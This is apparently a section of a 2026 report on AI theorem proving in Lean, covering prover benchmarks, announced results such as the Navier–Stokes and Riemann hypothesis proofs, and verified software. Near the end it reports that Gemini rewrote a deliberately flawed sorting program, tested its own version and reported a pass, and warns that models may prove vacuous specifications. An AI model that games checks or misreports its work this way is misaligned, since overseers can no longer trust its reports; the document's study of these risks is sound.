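Competition problems come with a statement already written. In 2025, a researcher at Galois, a formal verification company, tried something closer to ordinary work by asking Claude Code to formalise a paper on concurrent programs that he had co-written in 2009. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that he first installed specialised provers from a couple of recent papers and found that none really helped. They could prove individual theorems, but he also had to choose concepts, express them in Lean, break large theorems into smaller ones and work out why Lean had rejected something.

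Claude Code could do all of these with supervision. It wrote a plan from the text of the paper and followed it step by step, while the researcher managed the project and wrote almost no Lean. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of code, including 1,232 lines of proof. The agent also replaced a basic data type throughout the project, though it needed a second, closely supervised attempt.

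The researcher still thought the work had taken longer than it would have by hand. The most damaging mistakes were conceptual and caused no error in Lean. The agent would write its misunderstanding into a comment and later treat the comment as true. He trusted the checked theorems but was less sure of the definitions, which he would have had to audit himself. This was one expert's unsystematic trial of a 2025 model on a paper he knew, so it is weak evidence about speed today. But it shows an advantage of general-purpose models that the Putnam scores do not measure, because most of the work of formalising a paper is not proving given statements.

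### Open problems on a fixed budget

A model cannot have seen the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 unsolved problems from the many hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must produce a Lean proof or disproof that passes comparator.

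Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran five general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With larger budgets and various changes to the set-up, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
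| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the fixed budget lowered the score. But more money did not help with most problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no solutions.

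These scores depend on both finding a proof and formalising it, and Epoch AI calls formalising a result almost a separate project from finding it. An OpenAI model's prose disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and still get no credit for it. The test also included no specialised provers, so it shows how far general-purpose models have come in Lean but not whether a specialised prover would do better.

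*LEAP* provides some evidence on that question. AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof that combines general-purpose models with a specialised prover, had solved nine Erdős problems. LEAP proved all nine in Lean without seeing reference proofs. But Kung and colleagues chose those problems because AlphaProof Nexus had solved them, so the comparison could not reveal any problem that only the specialised prover would fail on. It also could not show how often LEAP would succeed on the wider collection that Nexus had attempted.

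### Where specialised provers still have an advantage

Specialised training still helps when a small model has to write a whole proof at once, as it did for Goedel-Prover in the study by Chung and colleagues. Kung and colleagues also cite FormalProofBench and TaoBench, on which general-purpose models often score below specialised provers. This advantage seems to disappear on harder problems, since Goedel-Prover solved none of the Putnam problems and only three of LEAP's sixty.

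Aristotle wrote a shorter proof than Numina-Lean-Agent for every Putnam problem that both systems solved. On A1, it needed 45 lines and 30 minutes, while Numina-Lean-Agent needed 365 lines and 97 minutes. Liu and colleagues explain that provers that build a proof one step at a time tend to produce short proofs. Shorter proofs are easier to maintain in a library.

Aristotle looks weaker on longer projects, though the evidence comes from a competing team. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised results from two research papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. Its developers report that Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. Aristotle was the only commercial Lean agent they could access, so they could not say how other specialised systems would have done.

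Specialist models could still cost less. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing one giant model with many small expert models, each trained on the concepts of its own field, with Lean as the basis for mathematics. They argue that running only the experts needed for a question would save energy and make it possible to use ordinary devices, but they do not measure these benefits. Testing the proposal on theorem proving would require comparing the cost per proved theorem, including failed attempts and the general-purpose model that does the planning.

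The published running times are not enough to compare how much computing the systems used. Kung and colleagues list total times on the Putnam problems of about 14 hours for LEAP, 45 for AxiomProver and 65 for Numina-Lean-Agent. But Numina-Lean-Agent worked sequentially, the systems used different models, and running a hundred copies of a model for an hour takes far more computing than running one copy for ten hours. Developers continue to build both formal and informal systems. Mistral offers Leanstral, an open agent for proof engineering, and DeepSeek, which makes specialised formal provers, also released DeepSeekMath-V2 for proofs in prose.

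### How general are the general-purpose models?

The record fits the convergence claim well in one direction, from informal to formal work. General-purpose models now match or beat specialised provers on the hardest competition problems in Lean, and they do better with a stronger source of prose arguments. This is evidence that d, which stands for that transfer in the earlier worked example, is high.

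The record provides much less evidence about c, the transfer from formal to informal work. None of these comparisons shows that training on Lean made a model better at informal work. A general-purpose model may also owe some of its skill in Lean to undisclosed formal training. The Galois researcher thought it likely that Anthropic trains its models on Lean benchmarks. If so, Claude's success in Lean is partly a product of formal work included in its training.

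That would be a route for spillover, but the amount depends on what else the Lean data improves. Spillover is small if a model learns only the names in Mathlib from the data, but could be large if it also learns to check its own reasoning.

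## Case reports: the mathematical results of 2026

Between May and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI models had settled a series of well-known open problems in mathematics. These problems are harder than anything at an olympiad, and the reports give some idea of whether each argument first appeared in prose or in Lean. Because the companies chose which results to announce, the announcements are like medical case reports of remarkable patients, which can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

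| Result | Month | What found the argument | Lean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | May | Unreleased OpenAI model | Came later, 1.2 million lines |
| Ten open problems | Summer | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | By the same model |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations under an outside force | September | Unreleased OpenAI model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | By GPT-6 Astra |
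| 722 manuscripts on open problems | October | Unreleased OpenAI model | Covers about 42 per cent of the main results |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Internal version of Claude, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | By Claude and Alpöge, 17 million lines |

### The unit-distance disproof and ten more results

The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row, each 1 from the next, give n − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that this bound fails for some exponent above 1.

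Specialists could read the 18-page prose argument like any other paper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers as inspired by the work, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Mathematicians who build on a result have a strong reason to check it. The much longer Lean version added certainty to an argument that people could already examine.

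OpenAI announced the ten other results over the summer, before it released Astra. They include a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central open question in group theory, and better upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space. An internal version of Astra found the arguments. People worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs, but says the arguments came from its system.

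According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem, at the public prices of its earlier model, Sol. Epoch AI's test of Erdős problems cost about $44,000 per problem solved. This difference does not necessarily mean that Astra found OpenAI's problems 200 times easier, because Epoch AI counted every failed attempt and required a proof in Lean, while OpenAI priced only the search for solutions to problems its model had solved.

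A reader relying on the Lean files still has to check the formal statements and confirm that the proofs use only Mathlib's three standard axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* adds that some tactics require the reader to trust more software. For example, `native_decide` has Lean's compiler run a computation and accepts the answer, so a bug in the compiler could let a false theorem through.

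Erdős problem 124 shows why the formal statement needs checking. In November 2025 Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had taken about six hours to solve the problem, which had been open for more than 30 years. A proof checker accepted the result. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the problem has two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important assumption in two of them. Aristotle correctly proved the version that lacks this assumption. That version follows from a known result and is probably not what Erdős meant.

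### Navier–Stokes in 105 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are:

> ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

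OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found such a singularity. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a new model for a few days and decided to try it on all the open ones. They gave groups of agents different versions of each problem and let the agents read stored web pages, run code and exchange messages within their group.

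In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean, about 16 per cent of the 105-hour total.

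That percentage compares elapsed time and is a poor measure of the two stages' relative difficulty, because they used different models and probably different numbers of agents. The agents on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems attempted. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which would put the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million.

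Only guesses are available for the Lean stage. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the proof, or about 66 years for one person working full time. A commenter on his blog estimated that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million and that human labour would have cost about ten times as much. If these figures are roughly right, AI has made formalisation cheap enough to follow a major discovery within a day, but not cheap enough for everyone to afford.

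The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* quotes New Scientist as saying that an AI model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. This evidence is second-hand, and The Week names neither the model nor anyone who checked the code. Even if confirmed, the result would be a translation of existing mathematics, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

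### Whether a forced fluid answers the prize question

The Clay Institute's official description of the problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, allows four answers:

- **A:** In infinite space, with no outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth.
- **B:** The same is true in a space that repeats periodically.
- **C:** In infinite space, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
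- **D:** The same is true in a space that repeats periodically.

A proof of any one of these is eligible for the prize. OpenAI claims C and D. A and C could both be true, because A concerns only fluids with no force acting on them. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest if nothing pushed it, so its breakdown leaves A and B open. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) points out that the result meets one of the prize's conditions without settling every case.

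The force also makes the problem easier in one respect. Someone can write down any flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equations and solve for the force that would produce it:

> f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Usually this force becomes infinite along with the flow, which proves nothing interesting. The hard part is finding a flow in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while it shrinks and speeds up.

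This dispute is about faithfulness, though not about a mistake in the Lean code. Lean can confirm that the agents proved statement C, but only mathematicians can decide whether C is what they wanted to know about Navier–Stokes. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

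A second dispute concerns how much credit the model deserves for the discovery. Fefferman called two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the heroes of the story. They had built singularities by combining infinitely many layers of flow, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had extended this approach with the help of several AI models, and by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. The rumour that reached OpenAI came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work.

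Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, and asked whether its models had had access to the drafts he kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reported that OpenAI says its Euler proof used a totally different approach, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. A Lean file can't help settle the dispute, because Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from.

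On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced that a fluid can also break down with no outside force. If they are right, statement A is false. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that their 79-page paper depended on a numerical calculation they had not yet released. Other mathematicians could therefore read the argument but not check all of it.

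### 722 manuscripts, fewer than half of them with Lean proofs

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. One unreleased model produced all the manuscripts, so they allow a rough comparison between results with a kernel-checked proof and results without one.

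Errors appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and its changes included repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some of those without Lean proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

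The three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proofs, since the kernel would normally reject a proof whose main argument fails because of a sign error. But Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* and Infobae do not divide the corrections into formalised and unformalised work, so they give no error rate for either group. None of the corrections they describe involves Lean accepting a proof of a false theorem. A manuscript with a valid Lean proof could still need correcting if its prose overstates the formal theorem.

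Even a full count of errors would not isolate the effect of Lean. Attempts to formalise a flawed argument tend to fail, so flawed results would collect in the unformalised group, along with correct results from fields where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The share of results with formal proofs may also vary between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof.

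Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. Each unverified manuscript needs an expert willing to read it, and the quality of the writing makes that harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw were better at citing other authors.

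OpenAI disclosed how many problems it gave the model, a figure that announcements of this kind usually lack. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* puts the number at roughly 4,000 and reports that the company published the results it judged significant. If each family of results corresponds to one problem, the published work covers about 9 per cent of the problems. This is not a success rate, because some manuscripts give only partial solutions and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI considered minor.

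Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. A model can look stronger when it chooses its own questions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports a complaint from Tao similar to Sutherland's, that AI companies in general rarely disclose the approaches that failed.

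### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Alice wanted to use her provability oracle to test the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros contain detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he released a four-page note and a library of Lean code, with no conventional paper. Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts, by contrast, had prose but no Lean proof.

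Alpöge's note gives some idea of how he and Claude divided the work. They started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution he wants to count. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counted with multiplicity, so this limits the number of solutions. The method detects multiplicity by differentiating, which can't be done with whole numbers.

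Alpöge thought of replacing multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes his account of Claude's most surprising suggestion, that a sum over the numbers up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge chose the direction, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered parts of the argument. According to Hindustan Times, he warned that his summary of those parts, based on a machine-written one, "might make zero sense".

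Alpöge could be unsure of his own explanation and still offer a proof that others could check, because they did not need the explanation. They needed the right formal statement, and one already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a project that gave Mathlib its theory of the zeta function and a statement of the hypothesis. In Mathlib it looks like this:

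```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A specialist can read this statement in a minute and then check the definition of `riemannZeta`, which people wrote before anyone was promoting a proof. The proof itself is 17,374,215 lines long and spans 175,187 files.

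Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof within a day. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, in a joint announcement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers ran Lean's official kernel and several independent programs on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the independent programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

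Sutherland's separate check shows that some of this checking is quick. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he compiled every file and ran the exported proof through two independent checkers, one of which took just under 28 minutes and the other just over three. He confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that its theorem was Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. He also examined whether it could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which helps test whether the formal definitions mean what they should. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

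A bug would now have to affect several programs at once. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is unlikely because programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages. The remaining work is mostly to understand the argument and find other uses for it.

Early reports said a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has since said this was a joke. He had not wanted to attach a badly written paper to such a famous problem, and he admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The line count was real, but much of the code was unnecessary.

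Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce two shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein checked the shorter one and found no errors. The kernel made this kind of editing safe because anyone could change the code and then use the kernel to check whether the proof still worked.

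There has been less progress on a version for people to read. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write an account of the ideas. The second draft ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that in December the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

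### Convergence without a measure of spillover

Models that are not specialised provers can find a research-level argument and write it in Lean. A single success is enough to show this, and there are now several, so the companies' choice of cases does not weaken this part of the convergence claim. Astra did both for the ten results, and Claude did both for the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic had already reported a smaller example, in which Claude wrote a prose paper on the zeros of the zeta function, two of the company's mathematicians examined it, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version that passed comparator.

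In these cases, the discovery generally came before the formalization. This fits the Putnam results, where a better source of prose arguments led to more proofs in Lean. It is further evidence that d, the transfer from informal to formal work, is high.

The Navier–Stokes case also suggests that finding proofs and formalising them can advance at different speeds. OpenAI used its strongest model to find the proof but a weaker one to formalise it. The problem had therefore not stayed open for lack of skill in Lean, and a better formaliser could have saved at most 17 of the 105 hours. Funding better proof-writing in Lean may do little to speed up discoveries of this kind, unless formal training helped the discovering model learn to reason. OpenAI does not describe the model's training in enough detail to tell whether it did.

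That question concerns c, the transfer from formal to informal work. None of these reports measures c or spillover into abilities outside mathematics. OpenAI says its new model had already shown unprecedented performance on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", before it tried the prize problems. The solution therefore resulted from a more capable model and doesn't show what had made the model more capable.

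Commentators disagree about how far these abilities extend beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky argued after the Riemann announcement that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything that people can definitively test, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. Neither offers a test of the same model on other tasks as evidence.

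Company reports can also mislead about what a model discovered. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of problems, did not know about. A Lean proof would not have exposed this mistake, because Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem is new.

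The events of November make one possible route for spillover clearer. Understanding AI estimates that Alpöge's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. Anyone can now train a model on them, including the steps of an argument that no person fully understands. Much of the code is redundant, so its value as training data is uncertain, and the 76,000-line version may be more useful. If such training improves reasoning outside Lean, publishing proofs for others to check will also help general AI advance.

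## Field evidence on using machine-checked proofs for safety

If formal mathematics makes software safer, as Ray hoped, the benefit should by now be visible outside mathematics. Provers have found real bugs, AI systems have proved programs correct, and some software in daily use relies on machine-checked proofs. But some of these examples owe little to AI, and others come from general-purpose models rather than specialised provers.

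### Leanstral and eleven genuine bugs

Leanstral 1.5, which the French company Mistral released in July 2026, is the best example so far of a mathematical prover being useful in software. Mistral trained it mainly for mathematics and made it free to download. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), it solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems written in Lean, at about $4 per problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580, at an estimated $300 or more per problem. Leanstral's score depends heavily on how many tokens it can use. With eight attempts at each problem, it solved 244 when each attempt could use 200,000 tokens and 587 when the limit was 4 million.

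Mistral also used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 repositories of code in Rust, a programming language. The process had four steps:

1. Aeneas, a translation program, converts the Rust code into Lean.
2. Leanstral infers from the code what its author intended and writes properties that the code should have.
3. It makes up to four attempts to prove each property.
4. If they all fail, it makes up to four attempts to prove that the property is false.

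This flagged 47 violated properties, 11 of which pointed to genuine bugs. Five of those bugs had not been reported on GitHub. One bug was in a function that decodes compressed integers. The function added 1 to its input, which overflowed when the input was the largest 64-bit number. The overflow crashed the program in the version developers use for testing and silently corrupted data in the version users run.

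The other 36 flagged properties, about three-quarters, were false alarms. Most likely, Leanstral misidentified the author's intent and proved that the code lacked a property nobody wanted. Mistral AI believes that ordinary testing would typically miss a bug like the one in the decoder, but it reports no test of other methods on the same repositories. Careful testers often try the largest possible input, so it is unclear how many of the 11 bugs required a prover to find.

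Leanstral also proved a limit on the time it takes to insert or delete an item in a real implementation of an AVL tree, a data structure that rebalances itself as items come and go. The time grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so going from a thousand items to a million roughly doubles the limit. Testing cannot establish such a limit. The proof took more than 2.7 million tokens.

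These results suggest that skill in formal mathematics can transfer to software. Earlier provers' very low scores on verification conditions had put this in doubt. However, the results may not be due to mathematics alone, because part of Leanstral's training was in a coding environment, where it edited files and ran commands as a developer would.

### Success rates for verified code

*P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks for verified code into three groups by how much the model must write. In the first, the model gets the specification and the code and writes only the proof. In the second, it gets only the specification and writes the code and the proof. In the third, it gets only an English description and writes all three. A customer who wants verified software usually starts with only an English description.

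Many of these benchmarks use Dafny or Verus, tools in which an automatic solver tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The programmer adds hints to help the solver, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a specification and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

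Bursuc and colleagues also reported that success on pure Dafny verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. These figures come from DafnyBench, which asks models only to restore missing hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 per cent figure counts every program that at least one of the models verified, while the best single model reached about 89 per cent. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an agent built on the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of DafnyBench's 782 programs, or 92.7 per cent.

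*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with an English description, a specification, a Rust program and a Verus proof. The best of the ten models tested in the spring of 2026 wrote correct code almost every time but rarely wrote a valid proof.

In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program in the VeriContest benchmark correct. They work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier. They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and AI agents proved them all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

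| Model | Task on VeriContest | Tries allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Code from a description | 1 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification from a description | 1 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Verus proof, given specification and code | 1 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | All three from a description | 1 | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Verus proof, for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs | 10 | 49 of 50 |
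| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lean proof, given specification and code | 40 | 1,325 of 1,325 |

Both the newer model and the chance to correct mistakes contributed to the jump. Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 problems in the fifth row on its first try and 31 more after seeing error messages. It may have memorized some of those Verus proofs, because they had been public since May. No Lean proofs of the theorems existed for it to memorize, but the public Verus proofs could still have given it hints.

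On Asymptotic's evidence, proving that a program meets a given specification is therefore no longer the main obstacle for programs of this size. But contest programs are short and self-contained, and Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how much of the result will carry over to their customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

### A verified hypervisor at Amazon

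A much larger proof covers software already in commercial use. Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Amazon's Graviton5 servers isolate virtual machines with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon's engineers verified in the proof assistant Isabelle. InfoQ (2026) cites a report that these are the first servers in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation.

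PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists what the engineers proved:

- **Functional correctness:** the engine does what its specification requires, always finishes and never fails with a runtime error.
- **Confidentiality:** an observer cannot learn a virtual machine's private data, apart from information that the design deliberately releases.
- **Integrity:** operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private data of another.

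AWS, Amazon's cloud division, points out that guarantees from machine-checked proofs cover all possible scenarios, not just the ones somebody tested. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the 2025 announcement of the work, says the guarantees still depend on accurate modelling. A processor fault that the model leaves out could break the isolation without contradicting the proof.

According to the announcement, the models and proofs were about 260,000 lines long, and they have since grown to about 330,000. The engineers planned for verification from the beginning, which is much easier than verifying a program not designed for it. Few companies will pay for work on this scale. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, the speaker says that most clients do not call back after being offered a project that would take four times as long and cost eight times as much.

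The Nitro proof is good evidence that machine-checked proofs can protect systems that many people depend on. It is weak evidence about AI, because the engineers used interactive theorem proving, in which people direct the proof. AI provers would improve safety further by making such proofs cheap enough for clients like those of Galois.

### Short statements and long proofs

Proofs that are easy to produce could also help people supervise AI. In *Asking the Right Question*, the AI researcher Brando Miranda responds to a colleague's worry that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output and trust it. Miranda argues that in mathematics people can let the kernel check the proof and check only the formal statement themselves, which can be far shorter than the proof, as it is for Fermat's Last Theorem.

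People still have to understand the statement, including its definitions and assumptions. Miranda expects the approach to become more important as AI systems produce arguments that experts cannot follow.

The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis closely fits his description, but mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before it was proved. Even in mathematics, people can dispute whether a statement is the right one, as they did over the outside force in the Navier–Stokes result.

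In software, the part that people must check can be long. *Isabelle/HOL*, an account of the proof assistant behind the Nitro engine, explains that the proof depends on descriptions of the processor, the Rust code and the required security properties. These descriptions take up much of the quarter of a million lines. A reviewer could perhaps read the definition of confidentiality in an afternoon, but would also have to trust a detailed model of a processor. The reduction in checking that Miranda describes is real, but much smaller here than for a famous theorem.

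### A valid proof of the wrong property

Miranda warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that finds the largest number in a list, with a proof that it works. The kernel would accept this answer, which adapts an example from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

```lean
def largest (nums : List Nat) : Nat := 0

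theorem largest_correct (nums : List Nat) :
    0 ≤ largest nums :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The program is supposed to find the largest number in a list, but it ignores the list and always returns 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0 instead of 7. The theorem is that the result is never negative, which is true but doesn't show that the program finds the largest number. A user who sees only the name `largest_correct` and that Lean accepted the proof will trust the program more, without good reason.

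Other mistakes are harder to notice. A reviewer might ask for a proof that no number in the list exceeds the result. A program that adds up the whole list would pass, returning 15 for the same input. The specification also has to require that the result appears in the list.

*Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs*, an essay by formal verification researchers, describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program without the flaw, tested the new version and reported that it passed. The essay warns that a model could do the same with a proof, by verifying a simplified program instead of the one someone intends to run.

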